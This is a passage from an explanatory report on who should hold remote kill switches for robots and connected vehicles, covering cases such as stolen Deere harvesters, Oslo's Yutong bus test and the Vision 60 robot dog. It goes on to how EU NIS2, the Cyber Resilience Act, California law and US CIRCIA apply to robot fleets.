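The repair has been slow because it involves radios on trains and along thousands of kilometres of track. Ministerstwo Infrastruktury (2025), the Polish infrastructure ministry, told parliament that the network company had begun replacing 500 old radio sets with sets that could use a signal that is harder to imitate. The company still had to study whether to change the signal itself. It could not switch off the old system completely until digital radio was running, and the ministry could give no date for that.

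By February 2026, PKP Polskie Linie Kolejowe was extending digital radio to a total of about 1,500 km, roughly a ninth of the 13,800 km planned. Its *Nowe odcinki z cyfrową łącznością kolejową. GSM‑R obejmuje kolejne linie w Polsce* (2026) states that the new system greatly reduces the risk of false alarms.

### The harvesters from Melitopol

The most popular example of a useful kill switch comes from the war in Ukraine. In spring 2022 Russian troops took 27 farm machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealership in occupied Melitopol and moved some of them more than 700 miles to Chechnya. Farmers Weekly's *Farm machinery stolen by Russian troops remotely disabled* quotes a contact who told CNN that the thieves then found they couldn't turn the harvesters on, because someone had locked them remotely.

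The story is plausible, but it rests on this one contact, whom Farm Equipment describes only as a Ukrainian businessman. He spoke of harvesters, so it isn't clear that all 27 machines stopped working. He also said the thieves had found consultants in Russia to try to get around the lock, and could make some money by selling the parts. A kill switch makes a stolen machine less valuable, but someone with enough time and tools may be able to defeat it.

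Accounts also differ on who used the switch. Farm Equipment credits the dealership, while the writer Cory Doctorow attributes the lock to John Deere. Doctorow overstated the risk in an essay on Pluralistic that May, objecting that anyone could do the same to farmers anywhere. An attacker would need access to the maker's or dealer's systems, though outsiders have obtained such access before. Kia's website let strangers register as a dealership, which was enough to start other people's cars. A false stop command sent across a farming region during the harvest could cost far more than the loss of 27 machines.

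### Who can stop a bus in Oslo?

In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, tested two electric buses inside a mountain to block outside signals. One was a new model from the Chinese maker Yutong and the other a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the VDL bus couldn't receive over-the-air updates. Yutong could access its bus over a mobile connection for updates and diagnostics, and this access included the controls for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or put it out of service.

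Yutong called this "technically impossible". According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company said the bus's communications unit had no physical connection to its steering, propulsion or brakes. It also said it sent updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that they affected only comfort, display and diagnostic functions.

The two accounts conflict over the power supply, which matters because a bus without power stops even if nobody can control its brakes remotely. Ruter's account is probably the better evidence because it is based on an examination of a real bus. Ruter found a way to reach the controls but did not report using it to stop a bus, and there was no sign that Yutong had planned to stop one.

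An outsider might also have been able to use such a route. Ruter's experts found flaws in a Chinese update platform whose customers include Yutong, and the provider fixed the flaws after the experts reported them. Sustainable Bus points out that the risk comes from remote updates in general, and that other makers are introducing them too, including Mercedes on one of its new buses.

Ruter kept the buses on the road. They were easy to isolate because they had only one outside connection, and Bus-News reports that removing the SIM card cuts a bus off immediately. Ruter also began building firewalls and a way to delay incoming updates so that its staff could inspect them first. This gives the operator, rather than the maker, the final decision on updates, though staff may struggle to spot a harmful change in software they didn't write.

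Other countries avoid remote updates. RSIS's *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026), a commentary from a Singaporean research institute, notes that Singapore's 20 Yutong buses can't receive them, so staff install updates by cable. England has about 600 Yutong buses, and Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026) summarises the British government's view that the risk is under control because workshops install the updates. Updating buses in person removes one route for a kill switch, but urgent security fixes then have to wait until each bus comes in.

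### A robot dog with both problems

The Vision 60, the Ghost Robotics robot dog described earlier, was open to both kinds of error. Its emergency stop needed no login, so a stranger on its internal Wi-Fi could stop it when it should be moving. An intruder could also use another flaw to lock out the operator, who would then be unable to stop the robot remotely when it needed to be stopped.

The false stop is the less worrying of the two when a robot is on a quiet patrol, but a soldier who has sent the robot ahead to look into a building might worry about it at least as much as the other. Because there was no login, an intruder could steer the robot as well as stop it.

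Ghost Robotics doesn't appear to have fixed either flaw. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) listed no solution in July, and Modern Robotics found the advisory unchanged on 4 December. An earlier INCIBE advisory, which also listed no solution, described how an outsider could impersonate the control tablet of an older version and take full control. The company may have fixed some of these flaws without telling INCIBE, but an owner can't rely on that.

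Requiring a login for remote commands would be an obvious improvement. A physical stop button on the robot's body shouldn't require one, because a person pinned under the robot can't type a password.

### Choosing who holds the switch

The cases suggest five basic designs, which a fleet can combine.

| Who or what can stop the machine | How a necessary stop might fail | How a false stop might happen |
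|---|---|---|
| People beside it (local stop only) | Nobody is near enough, or it is moving too fast | A passer-by stops one machine |
| The maker | The maker is slow, unwilling or out of business | An intruder, employee or government halts every customer's machines |
| The operator | The operator has nobody on duty or loses its connection | An intruder halts one operator's fleet |
| Two parties together (divided authority) | One of them is unreachable | An attacker deceives or impersonates both |
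| The machine itself, when it loses contact | The machine misbehaves while still connected | Jamming or a network outage halts many machines |

Every robot that can hurt someone needs a local stop, even if it also has a remote one, because no remote official can react fast enough to save a trapped hand. But local stops aren't enough for a fleet, because if a bad update makes 1,000 robots dangerous at once, nobody can reach them all in time.

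A kill switch held by the manufacturer is the fastest way to deal with such an update, and the manufacturer may be the only one who knows about the problem. That switch is also the most attractive target, since it reaches every customer's machines. For a household lawnmower, the manufacturer may still be the best one to hold the switch because few owners have security staff. A city with hundreds of buses can run its own controls, and has more to lose if a foreign government puts pressure on the manufacturer.

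The approval a stop command needs can also depend on how many robots it would halt. One employee of the operator could halt a single robot, while halting the whole fleet would require two people, perhaps one from the operator and one from the maker. The server could also stop the fleet gradually. If it halted 100 robots a minute in a fleet of 10,000, a false command noticed after ten minutes would have stopped 1,000 of them. In a real emergency, though, 9,000 robots would still be running after ten minutes.

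Automatic halting stops a robot when its operator can't reach it. This suits a floor-cleaning robot in a supermarket, but on a road it can turn a network fault into a traffic jam, as happened in 2022 when Cruise's robotaxis lost contact with a server. An attacker could cause the same problem by jamming the connection, without stealing anything. A robot that loses contact while crossing a road should at least finish crossing before it stops, and a drone needs to navigate well enough on its own to land somewhere safe.

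A gentler version of the kill switch gives each robot a signed permission to work that expires unless the operator renews it. If the permission lasts an hour, a thief can use a stolen robot for an hour at most, even if the operator can't contact it. A server outage of more than an hour would also stop the fleet. A longer permission makes outages less disruptive but gives the thief more time.

None of these remote designs works if an intruder controls the computer that receives the stop command, because the intruder can make it ignore the command. The command should go to the robot's independent safety layer instead. That layer needs its own protection, or attacking it becomes the easiest way to disable the robot.

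Makers also have to look for unintended kill switches, such as the ordinary management commands that attackers used to disable Viasat's modems. Requiring two people to approve use of the official kill switch achieves little if one employee can do the same damage from a maintenance page.

### California's two-minute rule

California law divides some authority over driverless cars between officials and the companies that run the cars. Since 1 July 2026, police officers, firefighters, emergency dispatchers and other emergency officials have been able to tell a company to keep its cars out of an area. The company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes of getting the message, according to the text of the law on FindLaw. Because the company sends the commands to the cars, a stolen police login alone doesn't give anyone control of a car.

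The law also covers individual cars. Each company must run an emergency telephone line for officials. A person must answer within 30 seconds and be able to immobilise a car or have it moved as the official directs. Officials at the scene can also reach the company through a two-way voice device in the car. If the car has an override that lets a person inside take control, the company must give police and firefighters access to it and train them to use it. The law does not require the voice device or the override access for heavy goods lorries, though regulators may set separate rules for them.

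The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced the detailed rules in April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. A company whose cars violate a restricted area may have its permit restricted or suspended. The company has two minutes to instruct its cars to leave, but the cars may take longer to do so. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department changed its definition to match the law after commenters objected that the draft went further.

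Sending cars away is often better than halting them, since a stopped car can block a fire engine. But this works only if the cars can still drive and receive instructions. It would have done little for Waymo's cars during the San Francisco power cut while they waited for remote staff to confirm it was safe to move.

The law is less specific about false messages. Officials can send messages by "commonly available communication methods", and the list of people who count as officials is long and open-ended. When an official wants to start sending messages, the company has up to 30 business days to set up arrangements, which gives them time to agree on a way to verify messages. The law doesn't prescribe one, and a company with two minutes to act may be reluctant to use much of that time for checks. A forged message should do less harm than a forged halt because the cars would drive away instead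 of stopping in the road, but they could still cause a jam if they all left by the same few streets.

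## Which robot businesses does NIS2 cover?

NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity law for critical infrastructure, has no category for robots, whereas California wrote its rules specifically for driverless cars. NIS2 covers businesses that work in a listed sector and are large enough, measured by staff or finances. The number of robots a business runs doesn't count, so a hospital with 20 can face strict supervision while a delivery firm with 5,000 faces none.

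The European Parliament and Council's *NIS 2 Directive* (2022) takes effect through national laws, which member states had to apply from 18 October 2024. Those laws can be stricter than the directive but not weaker, so a business whose coverage is borderline has to check its own country's law.

### Sectors

The directive lists sectors in two annexes. Annex I contains the eleven that the EU considers highly critical: energy, transport, banking, financial markets, health, drinking water, waste water, digital infrastructure, IT services for businesses, public administration and space. Annex II adds seven more: postal and courier services, waste management, chemicals, food, manufacturing, digital providers such as online marketplaces, and research.

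The manufacturing entry covers machinery, electrical equipment, electronics, medical devices, motor vehicles and other transport equipment. A maker of factory arms, humanoids or robot vacuums almost certainly fits one of these categories, and it hardly matters which, because NIS2 treats them all the same. The list doesn't include toys, so the maker of a talking companion robot might not be covered if its national authority classified the robot as a toy.

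The business must also provide its services or carry out its activities in the EU. If a company builds robots in China and ships them to Europe, its manufacturing probably counts as an activity outside the EU, so NIS2 may not cover it as a manufacturer. The directive also excludes police forces and armies, so it wouldn't apply to a police robot dog.

### Size

A business in a listed sector normally comes under NIS2 if it is at least medium-sized. The European Commission's *SME definition* treats a business as small if it has fewer than 50 staff and either its turnover or its balance sheet total (the value of everything it owns) is no more than €10 million. It needs to stay within only one of the two financial limits, as *CIRD91400*, a page of British tax guidance on the same EU definition, explains. If $n$ is the number of staff, $T$ the yearly turnover and $B$ the balance sheet total, a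 business is therefore big enough for NIS2 if

$$n \ge 50 \quad \text{or} \quad \min(T, B) > \text{€10 million}$$

A business counts as large if it has at least 250 staff, or if its turnover exceeds €50 million and its balance sheet total exceeds €43 million.

A company that belongs to a group usually has to count the group's staff and finances along with its own, so a corporation can't normally avoid NIS2 by putting its robots in a tiny subsidiary. Member states may count a subsidiary separately if it is independent, and they can consider whether it uses its own computer systems. A subsidiary that relied on its parent's fleet server would have a weak case for being counted separately.

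The EU chose this test because the previous directive had let each country pick the operators it considered essential, and the results varied widely. The European Parliament and Council wanted one criterion that would give businesses legal certainty. The test does this fairly well, since most companies can apply it using their own accounts.

### Small businesses that still count

Some businesses come under NIS2 at any size, including telecoms providers and the companies that run the internet's domain name system. A member state can also bring in a small business from a listed sector if it is the country's only provider of an essential service, if it has special national or regional importance, or if its failure could create a systemic risk or seriously affect public safety, public security or health.

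Public safety is probably the best of these grounds for a robot fleet. A government could argue that thousands of delivery robots stopped on pavements and crossings would get in the way of ambulances and wheelchair users.

These exceptions remove only the size limit. A company that cleans offices with its own robots doesn't seem to belong to any listed sector, so a government couldn't use the exceptions to apply NIS2 to it, however many robots it had. NIS2 separately covers organisations that a state has identified as critical under the EU's directive on the resilience of critical entities, which deals mainly with physical threats.

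The exceptions also depend on a government noticing the business. Member states had to draw up their first lists of regulated organisations by 17 April 2025 and must review them at least every two years. A fleet could grow from a few hundred robots to several thousand between reviews.

### Duties, reports and fines

NIS2 divides the organisations it covers into essential and important entities. A large business in an Annex I sector is essential. A medium-sized one is usually important, as is a covered business of any size in an Annex II sector. A member state can use one of the exceptions to make either of these essential.

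Both classes have the same main duties. Under Article 21, they must take security measures proportionate to their risks, including controlling access to their systems, preparing backups, handling software flaws and checking their suppliers' security. Senior managers must approve and oversee these measures and take training, and they can be held liable if the organisation breaks the rules.

Many of the failures described earlier fit under one of these headings. Access control, for example, would cover DJI's failure to check who owned which vacuum. But the list is general and doesn't include staged updates, emergency stops or limits on how many robots one employee can halt. An authority that wanted a fleet operator to adopt these measures would have to argue that they were "appropriate and proportionate" for that business.

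Article 23 requires organisations to report significant incidents. An incident is any event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services, whether or not an attacker caused it. It is significant if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others. A faulty update that stopped a courier's robots for a day would probably qualify.

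If the courier discovers the problem at 9 a.m. on Monday, it must send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday, saying whether it suspects a malicious act and whether other countries might be affected. By 9 a.m. on Thursday, 72 hours after the discovery, it must send a fuller notification with a first assessment of the severity. A final report, including the likely cause, is due within a month of that notification. If the incident is still ongoing then, the courier must send a progress report, followed by the final report within a month of dealing with the incident.

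These reports could eventually provide better evidence about robot failures than the press does. Member states send summaries of them to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, every three months. But the summaries are anonymous and combine many incidents, so a stopped hospital robot may appear only as an incident in the health sector.

A flaw that nobody has exploited is not an incident, so an organisation doesn't have to report it under Article 23. Most of the server flaws that researchers found in cars and vacuums would therefore have stayed out of the official figures.

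The two classes differ mainly in supervision. Authorities can inspect essential entities at random and audit them regularly, but they supervise important entities only after receiving evidence or an indication that something is wrong. This is a weakness for fleets, because a server that fails to check who owns a robot may work normally for customers until somebody abuses the flaw.

National law must set the maximum fine for essential entities at no less than €10 million or 2% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. For important entities, the figures are €7 million or 1.4%. In both cases, the percentage is higher once turnover passes €500 million. If an essential entity keeps ignoring orders, the authorities can also seek to have its chief executive temporarily banned from holding a management role there.

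### Four invented businesses

The following examples show how the test works. The numbers of robots are there for comparison, since they have no effect on the result.

| Business | Robots | Sector | Size | Likely status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot maker with 300 staff | 50,000 sold | Manufacturing (Annex II) | Large | Important |
| Delivery firm with 40 staff and €8 million turnover | 5,000 | Courier services (Annex II) | Small | Outside NIS2, unless the state makes an exception |
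| Hospital with 900 staff | 20 | Health (Annex I) | Large | Essential |
| Foreign supplier with 120 staff that runs customers' robots | 20,000 | Perhaps IT services for businesses (Annex I) | Medium | Important, if it belongs to this sector |

The robot maker has to protect the systems it uses for its own operations and services, including its factory and office computers and any fleet server it runs. The robots it has sold are mostly covered by their new owners' duties and by product law.

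Managing its customers' robots under a maintenance contract could change the maker's status, even if its robots and servers stayed the same. The maker might then count as a managed service provider, which is an Annex I business, and with 300 staff it would be essential.

The delivery firm is the clearest example of how the test can miss a large fleet. If it carries parcels, it probably counts as a courier, because the directive covers any company that handles at least one step in postal delivery, such as collection, sorting or distribution. If its robots only carry restaurant meals, it may not be in a listed sector at all. Either way, it is a small company, with 40 staff and €8 million in turnover. If each robot cost €4,000, the fleet would be worth €20 million, twice the balance sheet limit, but the firm would still count as small because its turnover is below €10 million.

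The firm has 125 robots per employee and earns €1,600 a year from each. If it grew at the same ratios, it would reach both 50 staff and €10 million in turnover at 6,250 robots. But suppose better software let each employee supervise 1,000 robots, and the firm rented them in a way that kept them off its balance sheet. It could then run 49,000 robots with 49 staff and a turnover of about €78 million, and still count as small if its total assets were worth no more than €10 million.

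A rival courier with 60 cyclists and no robots would be an important entity. That is defensible if the aim is to protect parcel deliveries, because staff numbers were a decent guide to a courier's importance when a person had to carry every parcel. But staff numbers are a poor guide to how much trouble an intruder could cause on the streets.

A government could use the public safety exception to bring the delivery firm under NIS2. The firm would then count as an important entity and face a maximum fine of at least €7 million, nearly a year's turnover, although fines must be proportionate.

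The hospital is essential because it treats patients, whether or not it uses robots. But its duties extend to any robots it does use, because NIS2's definition of a network and information system includes any device that automatically processes digital data under a program, as a delivery robot does. If the hospital used robots like Aethon's, it would have to consider their control server in its risk analysis and look at how well the supplier handles security flaws.

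The hospital can't repair a supplier's software, but it can put the robots on a separate network, demand fixes in its contract or buy from someone else. NIS2 works better for the hospital than for the delivery firm because a large customer can put pressure on a robot maker that the authorities may struggle to reach.

Whether NIS2 covers the foreign supplier is less certain. The directive defines a managed service provider as a company that helps to install, manage, operate or maintain IT products or "any other network and information systems", on the customer's premises or remotely. A company that steers and maintains customers' robots from abroad fits that definition quite well.

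The supplier could argue that it sells cleaning or deliveries, not "ICT service management", which is the directive's name for this sector. The argument is stronger if the supplier owns the robots, because it is then running its own equipment rather than the customer's. Remote help for people with robot vacuums at home wouldn't count, since the entry covers only services to businesses.

If the supplier does count, it must appoint a representative in one of the EU countries where it offers its services, and that country will supervise it. Without a representative, any EU country where it offers services can take legal action against it. Collecting a fine from a company with no office or property in the EU would still be difficult. The authorities may have more success requiring its European customers, if NIS2 covers them, to manage the risk from the supplier.

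The basic test does not include the number of robots, so multiplying that number in the table by ten would not change any of the four results. A larger fleet could still affect how much security counts as proportionate, or persuade a government to make an exception.

### Do robotaxis count as road transport?

Transport is an Annex I sector, but its road transport entry lists only authorities that control traffic and operators of "Intelligent Transport Systems". It is unclear whether robotaxi companies count as such operators. If they do, a large one could be an essential entity.

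Robotaxi companies arguably operate intelligent transport systems, which an older EU directive defines broadly as information and communications technology applied to road transport, including vehicles and their users. That definition could easily describe a robotaxi company's servers, which choose routes, assign passengers and direct cars.

The rest of the list is evidence against including them. The directive names the companies that carry passengers or goods by air, rail and water, but for road it doesn't name taxi firms, bus companies or hauliers, which suggests the EU meant to leave ordinary road carriers out. A very broad reading would also cover any large haulier that tracks its lorries by satellite.

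The argument for including robotaxis is still reasonable, because a robotaxi, unlike a haulier's lorry, can't work without its computer systems. But it's risky for a company to rely on either reading until a national authority or a court has settled the question. A company that runs driverless vans is more clearly covered by NIS2 if they carry parcels rather than people, because the courier entry doesn't depend on the type of vehicle.

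NIS2 might cover a robotaxi company that builds its own cars in the EU as a vehicle manufacturer. A company that runs another company's cars might count as a managed service provider, but this is as uncertain as it is for the foreign supplier.

### What product law adds

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU regulation on products with digital elements, fills part of the gap by placing duties on manufacturers of any size. It also applies to robots that foreign companies make abroad and sell in the EU.

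Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report product flaws that attackers are exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security, such as an intrusion into its update system. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours, as under NIS2. This requirement wouldn't have revealed most of the robot flaws described earlier, because researchers found them and there was no sign that criminals had used them.

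The main duties start in December 2027. Manufacturers will have to design products with security in mind, sell them with secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws, and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. They will also need a policy for receiving vulnerability reports from researchers. Hypershell, the exoskeleton maker that told IOActive it wasn't taking such reports, would have to start accepting them to continue selling new models in the EU.

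The Act also covers a manufacturer's remote services if the product needs them to perform one of its functions. For many robots this would include the fleet server, so the missing ownership checks at DJI and SharkNinja would be a product security problem as well as a privacy one. Robots sold before December 2027 won't have to meet the design rules unless someone substantially modifies them, but the reporting duty already covers them.

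Several kinds of machine are outside the Act because other rules deal with them. The main exclusions are:

- cars and other type-approved road vehicles, which come under UN Regulations 155 and 156
- medical devices, which would include a surgical robot but probably not one that carries linen
- certified aircraft and certain marine equipment
- products made exclusively for defence or national security

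The Act regulates products rather than how people run them, so it wouldn't stop the 40-person delivery firm from buying well-designed robots and then giving all its staff the same password. If the firm built robots only for its own use and never sold any, the Act probably wouldn't apply to them.

The EU's Machinery Regulation deals with tampering that could make a machine dangerous. As adopted in 2023, it replaces the machinery directive from January 2027. Connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, must not create a hazard. Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or deliberate corruption, and the machine must keep evidence of interference with them. Its control system must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to cause a dangerous situation.

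The older robot safety standards didn't explicitly consider attackers, and the new regulation corrects that omission in law. For instance, a manufacturer would find it hard to justify shipping every robot with the same default password for its safety controller. The evidence requirement should also help investigators tell sabotage from wear.

The regulation covers physical safety, so it does little to stop a robot that moves correctly from sending video to a stranger. It also applies to new machines, but factory arms can stay in service for decades. Cars are again mostly excluded.

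### What may change

In January 2026 the European Commission proposed amendments to NIS2 that would relax supervision for some medium-to-large businesses. Its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would create a class of "small mid-caps" and normally treat those in Annex I of NIS2 as "important" instead of "essential" entities. The Commission's *Annex to the Commission Recommendation on the definition of small mid-cap enterprises* (2025) defines these as businesses above the medium-sized limits with fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet within a separate limit.

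Under the proposed amendments, the 900-person hospital would remain essential, but one with 600 staff and a turnover of €60 million would become important and no longer face routine audits. The robot maker with 300 staff is already important as a manufacturer. If it also managed customers' robots, the amendments could keep it from becoming essential. The delivery firm would stay outside NIS2. The only equipment threshold in the amendments is for electricity producers, which would need more than 1 megawatt of capacity to be covered.

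The proposal would require any essential or important entity based outside the EU to appoint a representative if it offers services in the EU. This duty now applies only to certain digital businesses, including managed service providers. The change would make foreign robot services easier to supervise, though it might not cover a manufacturer that only exports robots.

Companies could also obtain a certificate of their "cyber posture" and avoid targeted security audits on the points it covered. This would save them money, but certification may not prevent breaches. Kia and Subaru almost certainly held certificates under the separate UN rules when outsiders got into their servers. The Commission also plans guidance to reduce the number of different security questionnaires that regulated organisations send their suppliers, which would help a small robot maker with dozens of hospital customers.

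Member states would have a year to apply the changes after they took effect, so they are unlikely to matter before 2028.

The companion proposal, the Cybersecurity Act 2, concerns suppliers. The Commission's January draft would let the EU name a foreign country as a cybersecurity risk, treat suppliers with ties to that country as high-risk and exclude them from critical infrastructure. Kitson's *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (2026) cites a Politico report that member states have abandoned the power to name countries for fear of economic retaliation from Beijing. Regulators would instead assess individual companies, and could still ban or remove their equipment. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) also reports that Chinese suppliers, including Huawei, could still face restrictions in critical infrastructure.

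Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, criticised the retreat, arguing that it could weaken the EU's influence. Naming a country would be quicker than investigating each of its robot makers, and would make it harder for a banned company to return under another name. But the Oslo bus test suggests that assessing individual products can be more informative than listing countries. Ruter learned what one Yutong model allowed its maker to do and how to isolate the bus.

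NIS2 allows joint EU assessments of risky supply chains, and regulated organisations must consider the results. The EU could assess fleet servers or robot controllers this way without waiting for the new law. A hospital would then have to consider the findings when buying robots, but the small delivery firm would not.

The EU is also negotiating where companies should send their incident reports. A hack that let a stranger watch through a robot maker's cameras could require reports under NIS2, the Cyber Resilience Act and data protection law. The Commission originally proposed a single EU entry point, where a company would report once and the relevant authorities would share the information, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

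The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October. They prefer a different arrangement, with one entry point in each country and a central EU information point, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). This would still be simpler than contacting several authorities, but it would simplify less for a company with duties in several countries.

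This isn't law yet either. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, and negotiations will follow. A smaller improvement is already in place, since a group of EU officials and national representatives agreed on standard NIS2 report forms in May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Network and Information Security Cooperation Group adopted common templates for incident reporting*.

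## What do US sector rules require of robot fleets?

The United States has no single law like NIS2. It sorts critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, but running robots in one of them does not necessarily create a cybersecurity duty. The binding rules come from separate laws on cars, drones, medical devices and government purchases. Several of the newest rules depend on a machine's country of origin, which is a poor guide to its security.

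### Belonging to a sector

US law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that losing them would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. Congress adopted this wording after the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Presidential directives divide critical infrastructure into 16 sectors and give each a lead agency, called a sector risk management agency.

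| Lead agency | Sectors |
|---|---|
| Homeland Security | Chemical; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; emergency services; information technology; nuclear |
| Homeland Security and Transportation | Transportation systems |
| Homeland Security and the General Services Administration | Government facilities |
| Defense | Defence industrial base |
| Energy | Energy |
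| Treasury | Financial services |
| Agriculture | Food and agriculture |
| Health and Human Services | Health care and public health |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Water and wastewater |

Robots have no sector of their own. A robot that carries medicines falls under health care, and a delivery van falls under transportation, even if both use the same AI controller and fleet server. So no lead agency is responsible for a flaw the two machines share, although CISA, the cybersecurity agency within Homeland Security, coordinates work across the sectors.

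A sector's lead agency mostly advises companies, assesses risks and shares information. Companies usually decide for themselves whether they belong to a sector, and taking part is voluntary. A binding duty requires a separate law or regulation, and an agency willing to use it.

Pipelines became subject to mandatory cybersecurity rules without changing sector. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had the power to regulate their security for years but preferred to work with operators on voluntary standards. After a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline disrupted petrol supplies on the East Coast for nearly a week in 2021, TSA ordered operators to report cyber incidents, appoint a cybersecurity coordinator and submit the results of risk assessments.

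A sector can also lose its binding security rules. CISA's programme to protect chemical plants from terrorism set binding standards until July 2023, when Congress let it expire. After that, CISA could only encourage plants to keep their protections.

The number of rules depends heavily on the sector. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 117 cybersecurity regulations for private companies as of June 2026 (GAO, 2026). They came from 37 agencies and covered nine of the sectors. GAO's main concern was duplication, since many of the regulations require similar reports. A robot company could instead have too few rules to follow if none of the 117 was written for its kind of machine.

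The government has also tried listing individual assets. The Congressional Research Service describes a national database that grew from 160 assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, and included petting zoos and water parks. A later, more selective list had 1,404 assets in May 2021, but CISA and others told auditors that it was of little use. A robot fleet would be awkward to list because it could be counted as one asset or many. New York once listed its subway stations separately, while San Francisco listed its whole light rail system as one asset. The fleet's server is probably the asset that matters, but it may be in another state or country.

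### Does the 2024 memorandum still apply?

The current framework comes from the *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (NSM-22), which President Biden signed in April 2024. It made the head of CISA the national coordinator, directed regulators to prioritise minimum security requirements, and called for a list of "systemically important entities", organisations whose failure could cause damage across the country.

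NSM-22 instructs federal agencies and does not bind companies, but an agency could cite it as a reason to write a rule that robot makers would have to follow.

In March 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14239, which requires a review of NSM-22 and aims to give state and local governments more responsibility. His national security adviser had until mid-September 2025 to recommend changes, but the review was still unfinished in July 2026, according to a GAO update. Nobody has replaced NSM-22, so it appears to remain in force, but it is a weak basis for new work.

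The delay directly affects AI-controlled robots. GAO had recommended better assessments of AI risks to each sector, and CISA replied that no sector assessments could proceed until the review ended. CISA expected to complete its response by 31 March 2027. Until then, the agencies are unlikely to produce a shared official view of what a misled or hacked robot fleet could do to a hospital system or a port.

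Voluntary cooperation has been disrupted too. In March 2025 Homeland Security ended the legal arrangement that let companies and officials discuss weaknesses in private. In 2026 it proposed a replacement called ANCHOR-CI, a set of advisory councils made up of operators and officials, as Smart Cities Dive reported. Robot makers could use it to discuss shared flaws with their customers, but it would not oblige anyone to fix them.

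### Seventy-two hours after an attack

The closest US equivalent to NIS2's reporting duty is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, or CIRCIA. It applies across all 16 sectors, but companies don't have to report under it until CISA's final rule takes effect.

CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 legal deadline for the final rule. Many companies had asked for a narrower scope and less paperwork. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) scheduled another round of online meetings for June 2026 to discuss these requests. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still pending on 10 November.

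Under the Act, a covered organisation will have 72 hours to report a serious cyber incident after it reasonably believes one has occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment after making it. For example, if a robot maker's fleet server stops responding at 9 a.m. on Monday, and at 3 p.m. the staff come to reasonably believe that an intruder caused it, the company must report the incident by 3 p.m. on Thursday. If it pays a ransom at noon on Tuesday, it must report the payment by noon on Wednesday.

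NIS2 requires a first warning within 24 hours of discovery, so the American deadline is longer for an attack without a ransom. The American duty is also narrower, because US law defines a cyber incident as something that happens "without lawful authority", which probably excludes a maker's own faulty update. The October 2025 Jeep failure would therefore probably not have been reportable under CIRCIA. NIS2 can cover such an update if the damage is serious enough.

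Until the rule takes effect, companies can report to CISA voluntarily. In November 2026 CISA introduced a more detailed form that includes questions about malware, hacking techniques and insiders. Mascellino notes that the agency did not say whether it would use the form under CIRCIA. The added detail should help CISA recognise attacks on several companies as one campaign, but it won't help much if robot makers choose not to report.

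### Three companies and the proposed rule

The 2024 proposal would cover a company in one of the 16 sectors if it is larger than the government's small-business limit for its industry, measured by staff or revenue. It would also cover some smaller companies that meet criteria written for their sector. The Congressional Research Service explains that CISA preferred a size test because it expected larger organisations to be more likely targets and attacks on them to do more damage. The final rule may differ.

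A company with 300 staff that makes factory robots would probably have to report an attack on its fleet server. It would probably be too small to count by size, since the limits for American manufacturers are usually higher, but the proposal has separate criteria for critical manufacturing that include makers of machinery. The criteria also include makers of electrical appliances, so a robot vacuum company might have to report as well. That would be slightly odd for a law about critical infrastructure, but useful if somebody took over hundreds of thousands of cameras in people's homes.

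A warehouse operator that uses 2,000 robots to move boxes is harder to place in a sector. If it handles food, it might belong to food and agriculture, which includes distribution. If it mainly sorts parcels, it might belong to transportation. Under the proposal, a company should choose the sector closest to its business, but a warehouse that stores furniture could reasonably argue that none of them fits. Once the operator is in a sector, whether it has to report depends on its size.

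A robotaxi company fits more clearly into the transportation sector, because that sector covers the movement of people on highways. A large company would probably be covered because of its size. A start-up with 50 cars and little revenue might not be, unless it belonged to a bigger group. Under NIS2, by contrast, it is doubtful whether carrying passengers in robotaxis counts as a listed activity.

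As under NIS2, the number of robots does not directly affect the outcome in any of the three cases. If the warehouse operator doubled its fleet to 4,000 and cut its staff, its status would depend on whether its revenue had also grown.

Even if all three were covered, CIRCIA would require them only to report incidents and keep the relevant data. It would not require the robot maker to give each machine its own key, or the robotaxi company to release updates in stages. Regulators could learn from the reports which protections were missing, but only after an incident had caused damage.

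### Cars with Chinese or Russian technology

The strictest new rule for robotaxis concerns their suppliers. In January 2025 the Commerce Department published a rule on connected vehicles that restricts two kinds of technology with links to China or Russia: the equipment and software that connect a car to outside networks, and the software that drives it without a human. A supplier can have such a link through ownership, control or being subject to either country's jurisdiction, even if its factory is somewhere else.

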